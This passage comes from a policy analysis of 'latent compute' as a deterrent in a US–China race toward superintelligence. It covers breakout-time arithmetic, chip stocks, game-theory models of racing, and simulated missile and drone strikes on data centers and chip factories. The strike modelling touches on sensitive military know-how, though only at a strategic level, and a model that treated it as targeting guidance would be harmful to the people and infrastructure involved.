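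Enrichment plants add nothing to a country's military strength until it builds a bomb, apart from the influence that latency itself brings. Data centers strengthen a country every day by running AI systems that write software, find security flaws and analyze intelligence, and by making the economy richer. A country could therefore keep a promise never to dash and still leave its rival far behind.

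This is the most serious difference for Fuhrmann's theory, because restraint reassures a rival about a decision the latent country hasn't made yet, not about what the country is already doing. Nuclear restraint also has a fairly clear meaning, because some steps toward a bomb, such as preparing a test site, have no civilian purpose. AI development has no equally clear line, which was Abecassis's objection to MAIM. The United States and China also have no treaty or inspectorate for compute that could define one.

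Doubt may also be greater with AI. A government can't be sure how capable a rival's unreleased models are, and might hold back for fear that they are better than they seem. Relying on that fear would be unwise, because Fuhrmann considers deterrence by doubt the form most likely to provoke an attack, and Iran's experience since June 2025 suggests that uncertainty about a program can be a reason to bomb it again.

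#### The rivals already have nuclear weapons

Fuhrmann counts countries as latent only while they have no nuclear weapons. Iran could not threaten nuclear retaliation when its enrichment plants were bombed, but the United States and China could if their compute were attacked. The 18 times that governments considered attacking nuclear plants, and the two wars against Iran, are therefore poor guides to how often nuclear powers would bomb each other's compute, and they probably exaggerate the risk.

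Latent compute also has a narrower use than nuclear latency. Many countries with latent nuclear programs hope to deter an invasion, but the United States and China already have nuclear weapons, which are a much better deterrent. Threatening to build superintelligence during a war and use it against the invader would add little. The main remaining use of latent compute is to discourage the other side from dashing to build superintelligence, so the most relevant findings on nuclear latency are those about arms races rather than war.

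The protection is weaker against covert attacks. Iran's enemies sabotaged its centrifuges with malware and killed its scientists for years before they bombed it, and a nuclear power might risk similar sabotage against another if it thought nobody could prove who was responsible. Like Iran, a country whose data centers kept failing mysteriously would have good reason to hide its remaining ones and shut out foreign inspectors. If it did, its rival would know even less about whether a dash had begun.

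## How much a head start is worth and whether the slower side can catch up

A reserve of compute deters a rival's dash only if its owner could answer in time. In the earlier notation, where d is the second state's delay in responding, r the time it then needs, b the leader's breakout time and e the time needed to exploit the lead, matching works if

d + r < b + e.

The delay d depends largely on whether rivals can tell a dash from ordinary AI work. The other three quantities depend on chips, on how well AI can do AI research, and on how quickly a superintelligence could change the military balance. Analysts can make rough estimates for the chips, but they disagree widely about how quickly the military balance could change.

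### The breakout arithmetic

Suppose a dash consists of one large training run. Its length in days is the number of operations it needs divided by the number the chips perform per day. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision developers commonly use for training. In practice it achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A million H100s therefore perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations a day. They would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁸ operations, and five million would need about 58.

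Nobody knows how many operations it would take to produce superintelligence, or whether a single training run could do it, but a run of 10²⁸ operations is plausible in the near future. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, which produced xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a twentieth as many. It also estimates that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, one would reach 10²⁸ operations around the middle of 2027.

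A million chips is also a realistic number. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of estimates updated in November 2026, about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so the United States then had roughly 14 million and China 2 million. Both stocks have grown since, but their ratio matters more here than their size.

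The table below assumes that each country puts half of its 2025 stock into a single run and leaves the rest for other work. It also includes Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, and a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | Run the size of Grok 4's | Run of 10²⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 6 months | 10 years |
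| Colossus 2 | 1.5 million | 10 days | 6 months |
| Half of China's stock | 1 million | 2 weeks | 290 days |
| Half of the US stock | 7 million | 2 days | 41 days |

These times are rough estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, which are less precise but run about twice as fast on an H100, so a developer that could train entirely in 8-bit would halve these times. The national times are probably too short, because a run spread over distant sites loses time to communication. This would hurt China more if its sites are generally smaller. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought in about a third of China's compute, and a government might find it hard to gather illegally acquired chips.

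If each country took 30 days to notice the other's dash and respond, an American dash would finish on day 41 and China's response on day 320, about nine months later. China's latent capacity would therefore deter the United States only if an American superintelligence needed more than nine months to produce a decisive advantage. If China dashed first, it would finish on day 290 and the United States on day 71. The United States could overlook a Chinese dash for eight months and still finish at about the same time, so on these figures its latent capacity is an excellent deterrent.

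The gap between the two finish times also grows with the size of the run. At 10²⁹ operations, the United States would need about 14 months and China nearly eight years. Neither would start such a run, because Epoch AI estimates that developers would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms than to start a run of more than about nine months. A country with too little compute would therefore have to build more before it started, and its response time would include the construction.

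A country that stole a finished model would not have to train its own, and its response time might fall to weeks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China builds it first. Running a stolen model would still require chips, so a reserve of compute would still be useful.

### The gap in chips and the gap in models

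China is much further behind in compute than in models. New computing capacity doubles every nine months worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that pace, a country with a seventh of its rival's compute is about two years behind. Yet Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's best openly downloadable model was about three months behind the best publicly available American models.

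A follower can learn from what the leader publishes and sells, and needn't repeat the leader's failed experiments. Chinese developers have also found enough chips for individual training runs. Half of China's stock of AI chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in two weeks, so the chip shortage has limited how many models Chinese developers can build and how many customers they can serve more than it has limited their ability to build a good model.

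A dash would remove much of this help. The leader would probably stop publishing its methods and selling access to its best models, and it would use millions of chips instead of hundreds of thousands. The comparison also covers only public models, and American companies may have better ones they haven't released. China would therefore probably finish more than three months behind.

China is unlikely to close the compute gap with its own chips soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundredfold advantage in AI compute production. Even if Huawei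 smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

American exports could increase China's compute much faster. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same raw speed, so these chips would raise China's 2025 stock from about two million H100-equivalents to five million. Half of that stock could finish a run of 10²⁸ operations in 116 days.

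In the earlier example, China would then finish three and a half months after an American dash succeeded, instead of nine. The United States could still answer a Chinese dash with six weeks to spare. Such exports would make deterrence more mutual, and these numbers illustrate the tension between export controls and matching. But the United States would also face a stronger competitor in every other use of AI, and officials who think a dash is unlikely would see little benefit in return.

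Chinese companies also rent chips in foreign data centers, which American export controls generally allow. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling don't include these rented chips. The chips help Chinese companies build better models in ordinary times, but the United States could probably cut off access to most of them in a crisis, so China could not rely on them to respond to a dash.

### Turning chips into researchers

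A state could also dash by running AI researchers. It would switch chips from answering customers' questions to running many copies of its best model, which would write code, design experiments and look for ways to improve the next model. Latent compute is well suited to this because the copies can work separately, so they don't need the fast links between chips that a giant training run needs. Data centers built to serve customers could run them with little alteration.

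Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fixed reserve of chips could therefore support many more AI researchers each year.

The researchers would also need chips for their experiments. Lee (2025) explains in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that larger data centers let laboratories run more and bigger experiments. The figure in the title is per month at the end of 2025, and Lee expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. If a country had a million AI researchers but few chips to spare for experiments, most of the researchers would be waiting to run theirs.

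How much faster research would go depends on how much of the work the agents could do. If they did half of it instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. If they did 90 percent, it would go ten times as fast. Because the speedup depends so heavily on the last few tasks left to people, a government could easily misjudge how fast its own dash would go, let alone its rival's.

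Whether a head start shrinks or grows depends on how much each side can speed up its research. Suppose superintelligence is 24 months of ordinary research away for the leader and 27 months away for its rival. If both begin a dash together and speed up their research fourfold, the leader finishes in 6 months and the rival in 6.75, so the three-month lead shrinks to about three weeks. But if the rival can only double its speed, because it has fewer chips for agents and experiments, it finishes in 13.5 months, and the lead grows to 7.5 months. The second mover's response would therefore be more timely than today's gap in models suggests if its compute reserves match the leader's, and less timely if they are much smaller.

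### Whether a lead would be decisive

A state that wants a decisive advantage over a nuclear power must be able to avoid nuclear retaliation. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make this possible. He thinks the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.

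A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt, since nobody could rehearse the attack in realistic conditions. An attack with 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 percent reliable and independent of the others, would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. Fearon adds that even a superintelligence could not reliably estimate the odds, because it would have no data from similar attacks.

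The intended victim could make the attack harder without any superintelligence of its own by using decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or choosing its movements at random. A missile defense also wouldn't stop nuclear weapons that arrive by other means. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon suggests that a nuclear power worried about its missiles might smuggle in small bombs and hide them in advance.

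He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size and strength usually decide the winner. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If this is right, a country could become far richer through AI and still be unable to conquer or reliably coerce a nuclear-armed rival.

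Fearon makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds. He also accepts that AI could make a first strike somewhat more promising and so provoke a nuclear arms race, and that it could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead might therefore be very valuable without being decisive, and could still tempt a government that cared mainly about Taiwan.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion by considering costs. It argues that nuclear retaliation is secure mainly because the equipment needed to prevent it is too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can always overwhelm its rival's defenses by building more missiles. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware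 tenfold for the country that leads in AI, while its rival's costs stay the same.

The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. It could launch radar and laser satellites to find submarines, follow them with underwater drones, and place tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survived its first strike. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, reducing the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands and perhaps weakening the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

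Pimpale's own figures suggest the savings could be smaller. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and overheads make up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI made all of this free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, the cost of parts and assembly would also have to fall by more than two thirds. Pimpale thinks this is possible because research and testing account for most of the price of many parts. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its components cost perhaps a few thousand.

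Even a tenfold saving might not be enough, because it would reduce the cost of the $10 million interceptor to $1 million, the same as the missile it stops. Pimpale's example of a successful defense uses a $100,000 interceptor, which would require a hundredfold saving. A country that AI had made much richer might still accept equal costs, because it could outspend its rival. The argument is therefore best read as a warning about a large lead that lasts for years.

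On either Fearon's or Pimpale's view, e would probably be long. Fearon thinks no realistic lead would allow a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, so e might be infinite. Pimpale thinks a realistic lead could allow this, but only after the leader had built and launched a great deal of equipment, much of it visible to the rival. In that case China could safely finish nine months late, because the leader's satellites and interceptors would not be ready, and China could use its own superintelligence to design countermeasures cheaply.

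CNAS gives a more general reason to expect a delay. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence. The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which CNAS says might sometimes be unworkable. Mazarr expects many small steps toward superintelligence, and the CNAS argument suggests many further steps between having it and benefiting from it. A superintelligence might shorten them, for instance by running automated factories, but those factories would also take time to build.

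A long e helps the follower only if it is catching up. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates economic competition after one country takes an early lead in AGI and finds two broad outcomes. Often the lead fades as the technology spreads and the leader struggles to invest its gains quickly. But if early gains feed further gains strongly enough, even a modest lead grows into economic dominance. This can happen even if AI doesn't improve itself, because the leader can use its products to collect better data and spend its profits on more infrastructure. The follower might then finish its own dash on time and find that the leader had moved further ahead.

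The study finds that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small. A country that relies on latent compute would therefore lose more than the days it spent waiting to see whether a rival is dashing. The advantage of acting early also gives the follower a reason to respond to weak evidence, which makes false alarms more dangerous.

### How the size of the prize affects restraint

Governments will act on the advantage they expect from a lead, even if the actual advantage turns out to be different. The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models how this expectation affects the chances of restraint. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at an ordinary pace and accelerating, which means giving less attention to safety. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives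 a smaller benefit B. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

If neither accelerates, each has an even chance of being first and expects (A + B)/2. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a smaller chance x of being first, so the faster country expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating alone is better than joint restraint if

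(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2. The left side is then 0.3 × 60, or 18. If c is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is 25, neither gains by accelerating alone, so joint restraint can last.

Latent compute doesn't appear in the model, but it affects two of its terms. A country that can respond quickly has a better chance of finishing first even if its rival accelerates, which raises x. It also gains more from finishing second if it finishes soon after the winner, which raises B. If x rises to 0.4 and B to 80, the left side falls from 18 to 2, and a cost of 10 is more than enough to support restraint. This is probably the clearest illustration of how matched reserves could keep two countries from racing even if both think superintelligence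 is valuable.

A country with an unmatched reserve has less reason to accelerate if it expects to win anyway. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same chance of winning at the ordinary pace, but the United States has far more compute than China. Suppose the United States has an 80 percent chance of being first if neither accelerates and a 95 percent chance if only it does. With A and B at their original values, it gains 0.15 × 60, or 9, by accelerating, half as much as in the even race. This effect could disappear if the United States feared that its lead was about to end.

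A high cost c makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If one country accelerates, both incur c, so restraint would only lower the other's chance of winning, and it should accelerate too. Restraint therefore requires each country to believe that the other is holding back, and Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would need ways to verify this. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a similar problem with sabotage: the United States and China would grow most by cooperating, but each does better in a single round by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons or preemptive strikes makes the problem worse, while shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could make cooperation possible.

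Ordinary business could also help. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries earn money in each period until AGI arrives. If p is the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given period, and both countries choose one policy and keep to it, restraint can last when

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F,

where C is what a country earns in a period if both hold back and F is what it earns if it accelerates alone. For latent compute, C − F would include the income a country gives up by taking chips away from customers. In the original example with c at 10, accelerating is worth a net 8. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, losing just under 1 in income per period is enough to make restraint worthwhile. If the chance is 50 percent, the loss has to exceed 8. The income from ordinary customers therefore does least to prevent a dash when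 governments think superintelligence is close.

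## Whether latent compute can be destroyed, and for how long

The breakout times so far assume that nobody interferes with the data centers. If a rival could knock out a country's compute for years, it might be tempted to do so in a crisis, and the country might be tempted to dash first rather than lose the chance. If an attack would set the country back only a few months, both could wait with less risk.

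### Concentrated and dispersed compute

AI developers like to put many chips in one place, because a large training run needs fast links between them. This makes each site valuable and hard to hide. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that an attacker can take a large site offline through its power or cooling, without touching the chips.

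Suppose an attack on any one site has an 80 percent chance of success. If a country keeps all its compute at one site, the attacker has an 80 percent chance of destroying all of it. If the country spreads the same chips evenly over twenty sites and the attacker strikes each once, the attacker still destroys 80 percent of the chips on average. But the chance of destroying at least 90 percent falls to about 21 percent, assuming that each attack succeeds or fails independently. Striking every site twice would raise that chance to about 96 percent, but 40 attacks would look like the start of a war, whereas a government might pass off a single act of sabotage as an accident.

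Neither the United States nor China depends on a single site. Even Colossus 2 in Memphis has about a tenth as much computing power as the United States had at the end of 2025, and Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 4 percent of China's total. Dispersal helps less against malware than against physical attack, because sites that run the same software may share the same flaw.

### Replacing lost chips

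A country that loses its only plutonium plant may have nothing to replace it with. AI chips are mass-produced, and manufacturers deliver more of them every year. Suppose a country's compute doubles every T months, an attack destroys a fraction f of it, and the rest then grows at the old rate. The country gets back to where it was after

T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

Losing half of a stock of compute sets it back by one doubling, and losing three quarters sets it back by two. Epoch AI's estimates of growth in the world's compute suggest that the doubling time, T, is now about nine months, so losing half would be a setback of nine months and losing 90 percent a setback of 30. If T were seven months, the same losses would be setbacks of seven months and about 23.

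This formula assumes that new deliveries shrink along with the stock, so that a country left with a tenth of its chips also buys a tenth as many new ones. That might happen if companies could pay for new chips only out of what the old ones earned. But if the chip factories survive and somebody keeps paying, deliveries can continue as planned. The recovery then takes only

T × log₂(1 + f) months,

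which is never more than T, because over the next nine months the country was going to receive as many chips as it already had. If the attack also stops chip production, recovery has to wait until production resumes. The table compares the three cases for a doubling time of nine months.

| Compute destroyed | Deliveries shrink with the stock | Deliveries continue as planned | Deliveries stop for two years, then resume |
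|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 5 months | 29 months |
| 75% | 18 months | 7 months | 31 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| 99% | 60 months | 9 months | 33 months |

If deliveries continue as planned, the damage also fades. A country that lost 90 percent of its compute would be only about five weeks behind schedule by the time it had ten times its original stock. Losing the factories can matter more than losing the data centers, because a two-year halt in production delays every later chip by two years and keeps the country at least two years behind.

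These recovery times are too short if the attack also wrecks buildings and power connections. Brookings notes that getting a grid connection can take years in parts of the United States. But better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dash needs. If they halved that number every year, useful compute would double about every five months instead of nine, and the first formula would give a recovery time of 17 months instead of 30 after a 90 percent loss.

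China would probably recover more slowly than the United States. In a war it could not count on American exports or smuggled chips, and Huawei could not make enough chips to replace them. China can also lose less compute before its response becomes hopelessly slow. In the earlier example, losing half its compute would lengthen China's training run from 290 days to 580, whereas losing half of American compute would lengthen the American run from 41 days to 82. China would have to destroy six sevenths of the American stock to reduce it to the size of its own.

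### A simulation of strikes

A simulation of missile strikes on American and Chinese compute includes both chip factories and better algorithms. It assumes that superintelligence requires a certain amount of effective compute, where halving the operations needed counts the same as doubling the number of chips. The simulation forecasts each country's chips and assumes that having more chips speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. It then removes some of the chips and measures how much later the country reaches superintelligence. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's compute but has only 9 percent by the time of the strikes, because the United States has closed some of China's supply routes.

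Destroying 50 to 90 percent of a country's compute delayed superintelligence very little, because so many new chips were on the way. Destroying the leading chip factories caused a delay almost ten times as long at its peak, but only if the attack came early, because by the time there was clear evidence of very powerful AI, the country had already installed most of the chips it needed. Attacking both data centers and factories made the delay shrink less when the attack came later. The most effective campaign destroyed 90 percent of existing compute and then 90 percent of whatever the country added each month. But no attack in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years, and the overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years.

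The defender could recover much of the lost time by using its latent compute. In one version of the simulation, the government gives nine tenths of the surviving chips to the leading AI project, which stops serving customers. This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on the factories alone, the project can end up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

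A country with compute in reserve can offset an attack by moving its surviving chips to its leading AI project. Suppose the project uses 20 percent of the country's compute and an attack destroys three quarters of the country's chips. If the country then gives the project nine tenths of what remains, the project has 22.5 percent of the original total, slightly more than before. A country that is already dashing can't replace its losses this way, because its reserve is already in use. An attacker therefore does more damage to a dash than to a reserve, which is a reason to wait until a dash begins, provided that the attacker would notice in time. Chip factories are the exception, because destroying them is most useful years before a dash, when the evidence of one is weakest.

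The simulation assumes that the defender keeps building data centers even if existing ones are attacked. Private investors and insurers might stop supporting construction, although a government could take over the spending. The results also depend on uncertain forecasts of how quickly AI will improve AI research. They cover only attacks on compute, and not, for example, attacks on researchers.

A delay of a few years is long enough to change which country reaches superintelligence first, but not to keep a determined country from ever reaching it. The attacker would have to hit several dozen well-defended sites in a nuclear-armed country and survive the response. This would be especially hard for China, which would have more targets to hit and is less able to strike across an ocean. If China attacked the chip factories in Taiwan, it would also lose access to many of its own chips. Even so,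 a state that is losing the AI race might accept heavy damage to its own AI industry if its rival lost more. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compares this to trading a rook for a queen.

### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

Iran attacked several of Amazon's data centers on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune (2026). *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) instead attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a drone that defenders had shot down. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

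Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into separate zones so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. This works well against accidents, but Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because Iran damaged several sites at once.

At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). In mid-September, the Bahrain region was still effectively offline, and AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the three UAE zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). AWS was replacing the damaged equipment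 but gave no date for restoring service.

A few drones had put large data centers out of action for more than six months. By then, most customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon was also spending $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure, so the loss probably made little difference to its total capacity.

An attack might interrupt a dash for less time than this case suggests. Amazon could serve its customers from elsewhere, so it had little reason to return quickly to sites within range of Iran's drones. A government in the middle of a dash would try to rebuild as fast as it could. Lost data would also matter less, because a developer can keep copies of its trained models in several places.

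Iran's strikes are weaker evidence about whether the United States and China would attack each other's compute. Iran was already at war with the United States, had no nuclear weapons, and hit sites in nearby countries that were not great powers. A Chinese attack on data centers in Texas would hit the home territory of a nuclear power, possibly as the first move in a war. Distance also offers partial protection, but James Fearon notes, in the same collection as Mueller, that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields there.

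Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers suggest that data centers are likely targets once a war has begun. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. About a month later, according to Clancy and Naugle, Iran threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data center, but did not carry out the threat. China or the United States might use a similar justification to attack data centers in a war over Taiwan, even if neither would start a war over AI.

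A reserve of compute also deters less if it is abroad than if it is in the United States. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. An enemy could attack these with less risk of nuclear retaliation than if they were on American soil, and the host governments might refuse to let the United States use them for a dash.

### The argument for resilience

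Frelinger and Mueller call their strategy AGI Rideout. In Cold War planning, riding out an attack meant absorbing it before deciding how to respond. They argue that a race to AGI is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI development takes, so it doesn't try to win the race or limit the pace of progress.

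Resilience keeps an attack from adding much to r, the time a country needs to complete its own dash. Countering new weapons lengthens e, the time a rival needs to exploit its lead. A country with both protections could still expect to catch up after an attack or a late start, so it would be under much less pressure to use its compute before losing it.

In his chapter, Mueller lists much the same protective measures as Mazarr, such as hiding and hardening sites, and adds backup capacity in allied countries and preparations to rebuild quickly. These measures are more dependable than a threat to retaliate because an attacker has to account for them even if it doesn't believe the threat.

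Mueller also points out the drawbacks of protection. The country must spend money in advance and accept slower progress, and a government that thinks it is in a close race will resent the delay. An AI industry has many weak points, so an attacker can target whichever ones remain. Protection also deters poorly if attacking is cheap, because a rival might try even with little chance of success. For example, an untraceable cyberattack that costs almost nothing may be worth attempting many times. Brookings doubts that even expensive defenses would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones.

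These drawbacks suggest that recovering quickly is a better aim than making each site impossible to damage. If deliveries continue as planned, a country that loses half its chips can regain its old level in about five months. Spare equipment, copies of models, and arrangements to buy chips from several suppliers would help keep the recovery that short. Because chip production is concentrated in a few factories, building factories in more places might do more for resilience than fortifying data centers.

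### How protection can alarm a rival

Supporters of mutual sabotage object that if a country protects its compute, its rival loses its only way to stop a dash and has to trust that the country will never start one.

During the Cold War, many strategists thought that protecting missiles strengthened deterrence but that protecting cities weakened it, because a country with well-defended cities might strike first and escape retaliation. Protecting data centers could have both effects. If they survive an attack, their owner can respond to a rival's dash, but it can also carry out a dash of its own that nobody can interrupt.

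Which effect matters more probably depends on how evenly matched the two reserves are. If they are similar, each country can answer the other's dash without sabotaging it, so protection mostly calms them both. If one is much larger, the weaker country may need sabotage. In the earlier example, an American dash finishes about nine months before China's response. If superintelligence led quickly to a decisive advantage, China would have to delay the American dash by most of those nine months. If the United States became so resilient that sabotage could delay it by only two months, China could neither match the dash nor delay it long enough, even if the American preparations were purely defensive.

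The risk of attack may be greatest while the new, protected sites are still unfinished. If a rival could delay a dash by a year now, but by only two months once the sites are ready, it has a reason to attack before then.

This objection is weaker if the rival never had much ability to limit the other country's AI development. The simulation suggests that even dozens of successful strikes would delay a determined country by a few years at most. Mueller points out that the United States would have trouble making its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure China even if it wanted to, because the industry is large, partly redundant and privately owned.

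Mueller accepts that a country cannot maximize both its own protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. But he thinks many resilience measures are unusually attractive because they give their owner little or no new ability to attack anyone. This is true of a backup generator or a second chip factory. That point doesn't fully answer the objection, because the rival is worried about the dash that the generator might keep running. Still, such measures have obvious commercial uses, so they should alarm rivals less than a bunker full of chips would.

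A country can have innocent reasons to put data centers underground. The UAE began considering it after the Iranian strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The strikes gave it an obvious reason, and few people would suspect it of planning to dash for superintelligence. If the United States or China did the same, its rival would be less likely to believe an innocent explanation. The country with the larger compute reserve could make its explanation more believable by accepting similar protection for its rival's data centers, and perhaps by letting the rival buy enough chips to match a dash.

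## Whether a dash can be told from ordinary AI work

A bunker full of chips alarms a rival because nobody outside can be sure what the chips are for. Ordinary data centers cause a milder form of the same worry. A country can match or sabotage a dash only after noticing it, and latent compute makes a dash hard to notice because the same chips would have been running customers' jobs the day before.

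### What satellites and sales records show

Large data centers are hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how small an AI data center has to be to escape detection. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size, so satellites can mostly find it. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. Chips can also be traced through purchases. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, though its public search for large sites has located only 15 percent of the chips.

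A government that tried to hide a site could conceal it better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply, so a secret site might not need the grid.

But 100,000 chips would take almost eight years to finish the 10²⁸-operation run in the earlier breakout examples. For now, a state that wants a quick dash has to use the large data centers its rivals already know about. It is harder for those rivals to tell what the chips inside are doing.

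### What the chips are computing

In a chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts that outside signals alone can show whether compute is doing civilian or military work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests power draw, one of the most promising signals. Some operations use far more energy than others, so the same power reading can come from a few energy-intensive operations or many that use little energy. In the worst case, readings from Nvidia's A100 chips could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. The possible hidden work fell to about 6 percent of capacity if inspectors could also rerun the declared work and restrict how the chips operated, but a rival watching from orbit cannot do either.

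A loss of service would be a cruder sign of a dash, since ChatGPT's users would notice at once if it stopped working. But a government could start a dash without interrupting service by using the half of OpenAI's compute that already does research and training. A dash that relied on AI models to do the research would be even harder to recognize. Running a million copies of a model is inference whether they do research or answer customers, so even a rival that could tell training from inference might miss the dash.

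Advances in algorithms are the hardest to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer eventually has to test them on more chips. But AI companies run large experiments all the time, so one more would not stand out.

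### The two errors

A government watching its rival can miss a real dash or raise a false alarm. A missed dash is worse for a country that relies on matching or sabotage. The time the dash goes unnoticed adds to the delay in the response-time condition, and if it is long enough, the rival finishes unopposed. After a false alarm, a matching country loses some income from customers and may frighten its rival into a real dash. Under MAIM, a false alarm could lead to sabotage of data centers doing ordinary work. False alarms are a large part of why some people think latent capacity invites attack. A country with resilient data centers suffers least from either error because it can wait for better evidence.

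How likely a warning is to be right depends on how likely a dash was beforehand. Suppose a rival dashes in 2 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of dashes but also report one in 5 percent of the years without any. In 1,000 years, they would report 18 real dashes and 49 false alarms, so a report would be right only about 27 percent of the time.

A 27 percent chance is below the 40 percent threshold for attack in the earlier model, so a government would ignore this report. In that model, the threshold drops to about 22 percent if the rival's data centers are as vulnerable as MAIM recommends. The government would then attack, and would be wrong almost three times out of four. If tension had already raised the chance of a dash to 20 percent before the report, the same report would raise it to 82 percent, which is above both thresholds.

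### Arnold's four problems

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM is prone to both errors. In his example of a false alarm, which comes close to describing latent compute, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials conclude that China is surging ahead and begin sabotage.

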